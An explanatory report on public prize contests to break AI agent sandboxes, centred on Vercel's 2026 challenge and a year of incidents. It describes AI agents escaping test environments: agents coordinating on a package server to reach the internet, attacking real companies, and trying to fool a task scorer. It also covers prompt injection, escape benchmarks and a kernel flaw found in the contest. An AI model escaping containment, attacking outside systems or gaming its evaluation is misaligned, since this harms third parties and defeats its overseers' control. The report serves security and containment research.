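# Public prize competitions to break AI agent containment, and the case for and against AI developers hosting them

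## What a containment contest is and what it competes with

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by reading files, running commands, installing software and writing code on a computer. Developers run agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment for code that nobody has vetted. Containment means the technical limits that keep an agent, and any code it runs, from reaching systems it is not meant to reach. A public escape contest is a time-limited event, open to outsiders, that pays people who demonstrate a way past those limits. Whether AI developers should hold such contests or leave the work to testers bound by confidentiality became a practical question in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its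 models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). The Stack listed Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI as companies with sandbox failures. In August, the cloud company Vercel offered hackers up to $1 million to break the sandbox it rents to customers. Anyone could open an account and try, so outsiders could attack a serious target without access to an AI laboratory.

### Containing an agent

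Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. The agent copies the repository, downloads the libraries the project depends on, runs the tests, edits a file and runs the tests again. It executes code the programmer has never read and reads text that strangers may have written. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a bug report, log entry, library or source file, telling the agent to upload private data, and the agent obeys. This is called prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it act against its instructions.

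One remedy is to have the agent ask the user before each risky step. Anthropic tried this and found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Containment instead limits what the agent can do, regardless of what the agent or its user decides.

The innermost layer is often a container, a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest. Containers use few resources, but all those on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let code escape its container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a microVM is a small, fast-starting one. The host is the real machine underneath, which may run sandboxes for many customers at once. Vercel (2026) runs the agent's code in a container, inside a microVM, on a host. The company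 assumes that hostile code already fully controls the container and the microVM's kernel, so breaking out of the container into the microVM earns nothing. The boundary that counts is the compute boundary, between the code in the sandbox and the host.

The bug-fixing agent could do a great deal of damage even if the microVM worked as designed. With an open internet connection, it could send the whole repository to a stranger, scan the company's internal network or attack somebody else's server. A sandbox therefore also needs a network boundary, a set of rules for which outside addresses it may contact. Vercel puts a firewall on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot alter it. The firewall intercepts outgoing connections and address lookups, reads the name of the site the code is trying to reach, and checks it against the customer's list. The customer can change the list during the job,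 for example to allow library downloads during set-up and block them before any generated code runs. Cutting the connection altogether would be simpler, but then the agent could not fetch the repository or return the fix.

Rules of this kind fail in mundane ways. Tuttle's examples include a lookup service left running in an otherwise disconnected sandbox, and software that treats an empty list of permitted sites as permission for everything. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR published a flaw in Vercel's own network filter in October 2026. The word "escape" here covers crossing either boundary.

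Stored credentials need separate treatment. Our agent may need a key to submit its fix, and if the key sits in a file inside the sandbox, any program there can copy it and send it to someone who can keep using it long after the sandbox shuts down. Vercel's firewall lets the agent use the key without holding it, by adding the key to a request only after the request has left the microVM, and only if it is going to the destination the customer named.

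*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 18 test scenarios in which a model tries to break out of a container. The container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so a successful breakout harms nobody. The tests use the capture-the-flag format, in which an entrant proves a break by retrieving a secret planted in the target. Models often escaped when the container was badly configured in ways that are common in real systems. Every successful breakout used a flaw that was already public, and no model solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Models can probably do better now, because success in these tests grew with model size and computing budget. The finding about bad configuration matters more for contests, because AISI expects such mistakes in improvised test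 rigs and fast-moving prototypes, which a company is unlikely to open to the public.

### Three things to attack

A contest can target the sandbox itself. The entrant acts as the hostile code, starting inside the sandbox with full control and trying to escape. This kind of contest doesn't require a language model.

A contest can instead target an agent product on a user's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on a programmer's own laptop, next to personal files and passwords. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a built-in sandbox that confines it to specific directories and restricts its network connections. Anthropic's documentation cautions that the sandbox around individual commands does not cover everything in a session. Built-in tools, add-on servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) share a single boundary only if the user runs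 the entire program in a sandbox. Flaws in a product like this tend to occur where its parts meet. InfoQ (2026) describes one that let settings in a repository run a command at startup, before the user had decided whether to trust the repository. The fix was to read such settings only after that decision.

The remaining target is the model's behavior under manipulation. The entrant tries to persuade the model to do something it should refuse, or plants text that misleads it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened a contest of this type in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks (ways to get around trained refusals) of models from leading AI companies, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

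Results from one target carry over poorly to the others. InfoQ describes a controlled exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. It did what an apparently legitimate user asked, without exploiting any hole in a sandbox. Even a perfect microVM would not have stopped the theft, which only a limit on file access or outgoing connections could have prevented. Conversely, any code running in a microVM can exploit a hole in it, however well-behaved the model that was meant to run there. If a company offers a million dollars for sandbox escapes and pays out nothing, it has therefore learned almost nothing about whether its agent will obey malicious instructions in a bug report.

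The kind of evidence also differs. An attack on conduct works some fraction of the time, so a contest over conduct mostly yields success rates, and somebody has to judge what counts as harm. The terms of OpenAI's bounty for safety problems exclude jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that a search engine would find. A sandbox escape is easier to judge because the entrant either reached the forbidden machine or did not, and Vercel would pay only for a live demonstration.

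Real attacks may well combine the three. For example, planted text might cause the model to issue a command, which the product then runs outside its sandbox, and a gap in the network rules lets the data leave. Such an attack fails if any one defence holds, which is a good reason to test each defence as if the others had already failed.

### The options open to a developer

A public escape contest is one of five ways to have people attack a system on purpose. Another is a standing bounty, a permanent offer to pay for reported flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised its bounty's top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026 and planned a security "sprint" with outside researchers. OpenAI's separate safety bounty covers prompt injection, data theft and disallowed actions by agents, according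 to SecurityWeek.

An invited bounty also pays by result but restricts who may try. For its biology bounty, OpenAI selects researchers from short applications and admits them to a dedicated platform. The reward is $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, roughly one method that defeats the model's safeguards across the board. A developer can also contract a red team, specialists who attack a system for a fee, or use its own staff. Private red teaming is the usual term for attack testing by staff, contractors or invited outsiders under confidentiality.

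| Option | Who may enter | Who sees the results | How testers are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public escape contest | Any eligible outsider, for a few days or weeks | The host first; the public too if the rules provide for it | A prize per proven escape, often from a capped pool |
| Standing bounty | Any eligible outsider, at any time | The developer; the public if the programme allows publication | A reward per valid report |
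| Invited bounty | Applicants whom the developer selects | The developer and the tester, usually in confidence | A reward per success |
| Contracted red team | Specialists under contract | The developer, which may release a summary | A fee, whatever they find |
| In-house testing | Employees | The developer | A salary |

A contractor's invoice shows how many hours the contractor spent on the attack. When a contest ends without a winner, the host keeps the prize money but may not know whether fifty capable people worked on the problem for two weeks or five people glanced at it.

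With an open call, someone also has to triage the reports, which means sorting them into valid, duplicate and invalid and rating the severity of the valid ones. Because breaking into another party's computers is normally illegal, the host also needs to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the stated rules.

### Who may publish, and when

Someone who finds a flaw can handle it in three broad ways. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, whether or not a fix exists. Under non-disclosure, the finder never publishes, perhaps because a contract forbids it or a buyer has paid for silence. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or on an agreed date.

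People fight over the date when a flaw is made public. Google's Project Zero is a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Before the team existed, its researchers had let software makers choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes then took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), so the team set a deadline of 90 days. A later update to that account reports that, by July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline. The team also reasoned that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so keeping them secret protects users less than it appears to.

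AI has strengthened that second reason, and the deadlines are now getting shorter. Until November 2026, Project Zero held back details for up to 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a flat rule that the team publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions remain, including for flaws that attackers are already using. Silvanovich's reason is that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out an attack from a published fix almost immediately. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in targets where it used to find a few a year.

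The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers, allows more time. It takes its name from the zero-day, a flaw that has no fix because the maker did not know of it. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days, down from 180, and the organisation credits the cut with helping to speed up fixes. If a patch turns out to be faulty, the maker gets 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the danger. If a maker misses the deadline, the organisation publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. It promises never to keep a flaw quiet just because the maker would rather not deal with it.

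Some disclosure periods are shorter. Dahlman (2026) wrote to the oss-security mailing list, where open-source developers discuss flaws, that the longest acceptable embargo for issues disclosed there is 14 days. AI developers also set deadlines when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. It also reports that separate parties are rediscovering the same flaws more often.

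In all these cases the finder sets the timetable for disclosure and the maker has to meet it. A contest can reverse that, because the host is usually the maker and also writes the rules that entrants accept. The host may promise publication, as Vercel did, or make silence a condition of the prize. But the host does not always have full control, because a flaw may be in software that someone else maintains. Vercel's microVMs, for example, run on Firecracker, which is open-source software from Amazon. An escape through a flaw in Firecracker would need a fix from Amazon and would concern the other companies that rely on it.

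### The case on each side

Supporters of public contests reason that attackers will probe these systems anyway. Vercel wrote that it preferred to test "on our own schedule, not an attacker's", with staff standing by to repair what entrants found. An open call can also attract people and methods that a developer would not have considered, and customers and competitors can check a published result.

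The argument for private testing is that a contest pays strangers to produce working escapes from a system in use, and the host then has to fix each one before it becomes public. AISI kept part of its own test set private, partly for security. Private testers can also examine source code and the internal environments where a developer tests unreleased models, both of which a public contest would ordinarily exclude.

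## Escapes from private test environments in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models escaped from several private test environments and got into other organisations' computers. At OpenAI, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that the company ran inside its own research network. In tests that the contractor Irregular ran for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but they had a live one. Some news reports treated the two cases as one. The distinction matters for public contests because outsiders could conceivably have found the software flaws, but only Irregular and its clients could have checked the connection.

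### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. Its agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents' containers had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could connect to outside sites.

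Agents had been misusing the server for two months by then. In May, one of them needed a file it could not download and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI discovered the takeover only on 4 July, when the agents' traffic brought the server down. It rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July.

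Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. The next day, two of them separately took control of the virtual machine around their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went out through Artifactory instead. Agents collected Hugging Face access tokens that users had left publicly exposed and combined them with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

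Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose model was responsible. Its staff had used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, switching to an openly available model because commercial ones refused to process the attack data. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside its network. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI sent credentials it had found among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

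Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to their tasks. METR's team instead concluded, from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's finding is more specific, but AI tools did much of the reading and OpenAI could redact the text.

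In both accounts, tasks that may have had no solution played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR did not examine OpenAI's security response or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of how containment failed and who overlooked which alert comes from OpenAI alone.

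### Irregular's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs led to break-ins at three outside organisations. All six involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers before release. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges against invented companies. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online.

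In four of the runs, the invented company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Its early reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it later convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic found it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but cautioned that three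 uncontrolled cases are weak evidence.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because an invented name matched a real domain. A day later, Meta confirmed that its AI had hacked a company during a misconfigured evaluation (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this too happened because a fictitious company shared its name with a real one. According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems.

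Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee access a company's database. Staff had checked the company's invented name against existing companies but missed a little-known domain. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It says they were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are mostly attacks. Anthropic's figures work out to about one run in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's rate.

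The number of scenarios is disputed. Anthropic says each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario. Irregular's explanation fits the runs at all three developers in which an invented name matched a real domain, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Anthropic describes both of those in detail, which makes its count more credible.

The companies also assign blame differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed the breach on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction to that effect. Irregular has promised to document the set-up of each test more clearly with its clients, which fits Anthropic's account. Neither company says who was supposed to switch the connection off.

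OpenAI's August statement also covers a case at AISI. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed which systems were in and out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI identified 19 events that went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

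The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research network, and OpenAI described the Irregular and AISI cases as separate from it in its August statement. EDRM (2026), an organisation for legal and data professionals, made the same distinction. With so many disclosures in two weeks, some coverage conflated the incidents. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* wrongly stated that every incident so far had involved Irregular's environment, and The Next Web (2026) wrongly included the Hugging Face breach in the same pattern.

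| Where the test ran | Models involved | Internet access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research network | An unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, except through approved services | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a package server, and staff underrated early alerts |
| Irregular's environment | Three Claude models, OpenAI models, Muse Spark 1.1 | On by mistake | Nobody checked the connection, and in several runs an invented name matched a real domain |
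| AISI's test range | GPT-5.6 Sol and another laboratory's models | On by design | Instructions did not say how agents could use the connection |

### What a public contest could have found

Skilled outsiders with a test copy and a large enough reward might have found some of the flaws in Artifactory first. These were the flaws they were most likely to find, because Artifactory is a commercial product that many companies run themselves. Willison (2026) pointed out that the release notes for one update list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

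A prize for breaking OpenAI's sandbox might still have missed these flaws. Entrants attack what the rules put in scope, and a host can easily leave out a supporting service that another company wrote. To find them, OpenAI would have had to build a replica of its test environment, including the package server and the shared login that many research jobs used, and pay people to reach the internet from inside it. This seems feasible. The replica would need no confidential data or unreleased model, because a human entrant can do what the hostile code would do.

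OpenAI's other failures are harder to attribute to a lack of outside testing. On 19 July, agents took over a machine in its network through a kernel flaw that was already public. OpenAI could have prevented this by patching the flaw promptly. By late May, the company's own agents had also shown a way to escape while a team watched. A contest might have found more flaws, but OpenAI had not yet acted on this warning.

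A contest would not have caught Irregular's error. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, with settings that vary from one experiment to the next. A public copy of the environment would have had its own settings, so contestants could have found it secure while a connection was left on elsewhere. Irregular could have run a much cheaper check by trying to open an outside web page from within the sandbox before each run. Anthropic's list of missed safeguards starts with validating internet access before the test, followed by live monitoring of the logs.

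The AISI case concerned the agents' conduct, since they were allowed online and misused that access. A public contest can test how a released model behaves with an internet connection, but it could hardly reproduce AISI's test, because the institute had switched off the filters that limit hacking. A developer that offered the public a model without those filters would be giving strangers an attack tool. The same objection applies to offering the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, a model OpenAI never intended to release.

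### How well models escape in controlled tests

Prize contests test whether people can break a sandbox, but the sandbox has to contain a model. AISI's escape test, SandboxEscapeBench, provides evidence about models. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full. Of its 18 levels, four involve orchestration (the software that manages groups of containers), eight involve the runtime (which starts and confines each container), and six involve the kernel. Security experts rated each level from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to solve it. The testers told the models that they were in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness had been planted. Each model had five attempts per level and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

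In the original round, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the openly available GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in 18% and 16%. The newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, partly because it often gave up. When an attack needed several steps, known flaws in the runtime and kernel were harder to exploit than careless settings. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts on levels rated 3 for difficulty, and no model solved a level rated 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

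Those results were out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every public level at least once in five attempts, including those no earlier model had solved. It could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the original limit, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a longer run. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of its failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and cut the agent off.

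The testers had put a known weakness into every level, and nobody was monitoring for intruders, so Mythos Preview's perfect score does not mean that it can break out of a carefully maintained container. Models also found four routes that the security specialists who built the environment had not intended, some of them through default login details.

All the levels AISI published rely on known classes of flaw. It held others back for security and to keep the test valid, since a test loses its value if models can learn the answers or look them up. This is a realistic worry, as OpenAI's agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to another security benchmark, CyberGym, during the Hugging Face attack. A contest host faces a similar choice over winning methods, because publishing them helps other defenders but also makes the methods available to agents. OpenAI's agents took over the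 machine on 19 July using a published exploit that they had fetched and adapted.

SandboxEscapeBench leaves out escapes from virtual machines, the barrier that commercial sandboxes such as Vercel's rely on. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes attempts at such escapes. An engineer at the security firm had preview access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and asked it to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a secret file on the host. The engineer counts three escapes, but the first was a near miss in which the agent's attack on a recently disclosed kernel flaw froze the computer. After an update, the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached that version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped again by chaining four flaws,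 three of them zero-days.

Firecracker, the microVM software that Vercel's sandbox runs on, did better. Its designers kept it small to leave less to attack. The agent froze the machine using kernel flaws for which fixes already existed, but it did not escape. The engineer thought it might have escaped with more time.

These were one person's experiments on one computer, with an old Linux release and some protections against hardware attacks switched off. The post suggests that Firecracker is the harder of the two targets, but not by how much, because it doesn't say how long the Firecracker run lasted. A flaw also later came to light in the kernel beneath Firecracker. The experiments suggest that a company would learn little by paying people to break a poorly patched virtual machine if an agent can do it in an afternoon. A fully patched microVM is a more sensible target, because the agent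 failed there and people may still find something it missed.

OpenAI has moved its own research jobs into microVMs and removed Artifactory from that environment. It also plans to have its models attack its defences continuously. If that works, it will be a faster alternative to public contests, but no one outside OpenAI will be told what the models find.

### The response of regulators

The first reactions in the United States were political. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), dated 7 August, described the summer's breaches as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies without authorisation. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, noted that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required OpenAI to report its breach.

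Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had first looked at documents the companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions concern the Hugging Face breach, in which agents broke out of a sandbox, and Anthropic's three incidents, in which somebody had left the sandbox open.

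It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers either. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proceedings could begin that month or slip into January, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

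## The Vercel Sandbox challenge of August 2026

Vercel's contest, held from 18 August to 1 September 2026, is the closest existing example of a public escape contest for AI agents. It opened a few weeks after the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became public. The target was a commercial sandbox that was running customers' work. One entrant found a Linux flaw that was about 18 years old and also put many other companies at risk. Vercel could not fix it alone. The most instructive part is the ten weeks after the contest closed, when the flaw became public in stages while other operators waited for a fix.

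Vercel had already started a private bug bounty in August 2025 and later opened a public one for its open-source projects, such as the web framework Next.js, according to Riancho in *The Vercel OSS Bug Bounty program is now available*. Shortly before the challenge, its chief technology officer also had an AI model try to escape the sandbox. The model had no safeguards and was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Vercel reports that the model did not escape, but that it mapped the microVM's kernel, built a virtual machine to test ideas, and wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed inputs to find ones that break it. Vercel doesn't say how long the model ran or what the test cost, so the model's failure to escape is weak evidence that the sandbox was secure.

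Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, told The Stack that he hoped the contest would test the sandbox and also show what frontier models can and cannot do against real defences. He promised to patch any escapes and share the findings.

### What the rules rewarded

The contest ran on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive and pay for reports of flaws. Awards ranged from $1,000 for the least serious flaws to $50,000, with critical ones starting at $25,000. The pool held $1 million, enough for twenty awards at the top rate. Vercel set each award by the greatest impact the entrant could demonstrate, so an entrant who noticed odd behavior at the edge of the sandbox had a reason to investigate how much damage it could do. The top rate was for a flaw that lets an attacker read or change another customer's data, so it depended on the potential harm to customers rather than the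 cleverness of the attack.

Vercel paid once per root cause. This prevents an entrant from splitting one flaw into several reports, one for each effect. The Linux flaw had three distinct effects but a single cause, so it earned one award. The drawback is that an entrant who has already qualified for the maximum earns nothing more by exploring the flaw further. The finder of the Linux flaw carried on anyway, but he works for a security firm, which gains from being known for such work.

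Entrants could win only by breaking the boundary on a running sandbox. Vercel refused reports based only on static analysis, which means reading code without running it. This kept out plausible but wrong reports, which AI tools can now write in bulk, and simplified triage because somebody could repeat the demonstration. The rule also excluded anyone who found a real flaw but could not build a working attack within two weeks. Vercel would presumably have wanted to hear about those flaws too, and a small payment for a well-argued lead would have given people a reason to report them.

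Proving an attack live is also dangerous because Vercel's host machines run sandboxes for many customers. An entrant can open two accounts and attack one from the other without touching a stranger's data, but if the host crashes, everyone on it loses their work. The scope included crashing another customer's sandbox, and the pay scale rewarded demonstrated impact, so a reckless entrant had some reason to try crashing a host. The finder of the Linux flaw tested crashes only on his own machines. An organizer could avoid relying on such restraint by setting aside a few machines for entrants and planting a secret on each, as in capture the flag, so that entrants could prove even the most destructive attacks live.

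Entrants could win at the compute boundary by getting from the microVM into the host or another customer's sandbox. They could also win at the network boundary by reaching a site the customer had not approved, sending data out, or obtaining credentials that the firewall is supposed to keep out of the sandbox. Including the firewall made the contest much more relevant to the summer's breaches, because OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through an approved package server. If Vercel had paid only for escapes to the host, entrants would have had no reason to look for such routes.

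Escapes from the container into the microVM earned nothing. This rule spared Vercel's staff many reports about a barrier the company does not rely on, and pushed entrants towards the harder problem. But many agents run in containers with no virtual machine around them, and their operators could learn nothing from such a contest about how well containers hold.

The programme page also listed classes of flaw that Vercel would count as duplicates. Such a list keeps entrants from spending days on flaws the company already knows about, and the company from paying for them. If some of the listed flaws remain unfixed, though, the list also gives attackers a hint about where to look.

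Two weeks is a short time in which to attack a microVM from scratch. The deadline, and the warning that the contest would end early if the prize money ran out, favoured people who already had tools built and reported quickly. The fixed dates also meant that Vercel knew when to have its engineers ready. It allowed itself another month after closing to sort the reports, and planned to issue fixes and payments as it confirmed each one. Anyone who found a flaw in the third week was too late for the prize and had never accepted the contest's terms.

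Vercel promised to credit every researcher whose report proved valid and to publish the techniques along with its fixes. This matters most to small security firms, for which public credit on a well-known target can be worth more than the award. A client that hired such a firm privately would normally have to pay it to keep its work confidential.

### A flaw in the host's kernel

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw and named it PwnEscape. It is listed as CVE-2026-99999 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Broadly, it is an input validation failure in which the host's kernel accepted information about network traffic that came from inside the virtual machine without properly checking it.

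Yibelo demonstrated less on Vercel's live service than some of the first reports suggested. From inside a sandbox, he read memory belonging to the host, which Vercel confirmed, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The same flaw can also be used to crash the host or take control of it, but Yibelo did both only on his own machines, which he had set up to resemble Vercel's. He described the takeover as "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". Root is the account with full administrative power over a Linux machine.

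Each packet that left the sandbox could bring back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, roughly the length of a long password. Nothing limited how many packets the sandbox could send, and retrieving a megabyte would take about 31,000, which is an unremarkable amount of traffic. The potential harm depended on what the memory contained. The Hacker News reports that, according to Vercel, no entrant demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets or application data.

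Vercel nonetheless appears to have paid the maximum. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) gives the award as $50,000, citing another news site. If the figure is correct, Vercel paid its rate for exposing another customer's data even though nobody had retrieved any, presumably because the host handles data for every sandbox on it. That seems a sensible reading of its rules, since Yibelo would otherwise have had to keep extracting memory until he found another customer's data.

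The award was a twentieth of the pool and a fifth of the $250,000 that Google paid for a different flaw, as reported in Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The whole contest cost more than this award because it also involved smaller awards, HackerOne's services and weeks of engineers' time.

The flaw was in the networking code of the host's kernel, outside the parts of the sandbox that Vercel and Amazon had designed for isolation. Firecracker is small and leaves little to attack, but traffic from a microVM also passes through this kernel code, which is far larger and much older. The Hacker News reports that Yibelo's firm considered Vercel's sandbox better protected than is usual in the industry and found no mistake in its configuration. So neither a configuration review nor a careful reading of Firecracker's code would have revealed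 the flaw.

Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in the work. His team used its own system to run the model and keep track of hypotheses, readings of code, failed attempts and test results over long research sessions. People chose the direction, challenged the model's proposals, and tested promising ideas on real kernels on machines they controlled.

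In two earlier tests with less human steering, neither Vercel's open-weight model nor the agent at Trail of Bits escaped from Firecracker. The people at pwn.ai probably deserve much of the credit for the different result in the contest. But the tests also differed in model, running time and which parts of the host they examined, so comparing them doesn't show whether a model working alone would have found the flaw. The contest partly answers Rauch's question about frontier models by showing that a skilled team using one can find a way to read a well-defended host's memory.

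### From private report to public demonstration

Yibelo reported the flaw privately through the challenge, which closed on 1 September. The table below shows what other operators of virtual machines could have known and done from then on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What other operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August to 1 September | The challenge takes reports, including the one from pwn.ai | Nothing, since the flaw was not public |
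| 3 October | Rauch confirms on X that the challenge has turned up a zero-day | Very little, with no CVE number, affected versions or patch details |
| By 15 October | A fix by Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat enters the main version of Linux | Build a kernel from the latest source, or wait for a packaged one |
| 15 October | pwn.ai publishes its account of the flaw | The same, now with a clear reason to hurry |
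| 16 October | AlmaLinux offers patched kernels for testing | Install a test version, or wait for the finished one |
| 8 November | News appears of a fuller demonstration against Firecracker | Install the fix, wherever the supplier of the operating system had released it |

If the report arrived within the two weeks, pwn.ai published 44 to 58 days later. That is well within the 90 days that Project Zero allows, and also within the 60-day limit it will apply from February 2027.

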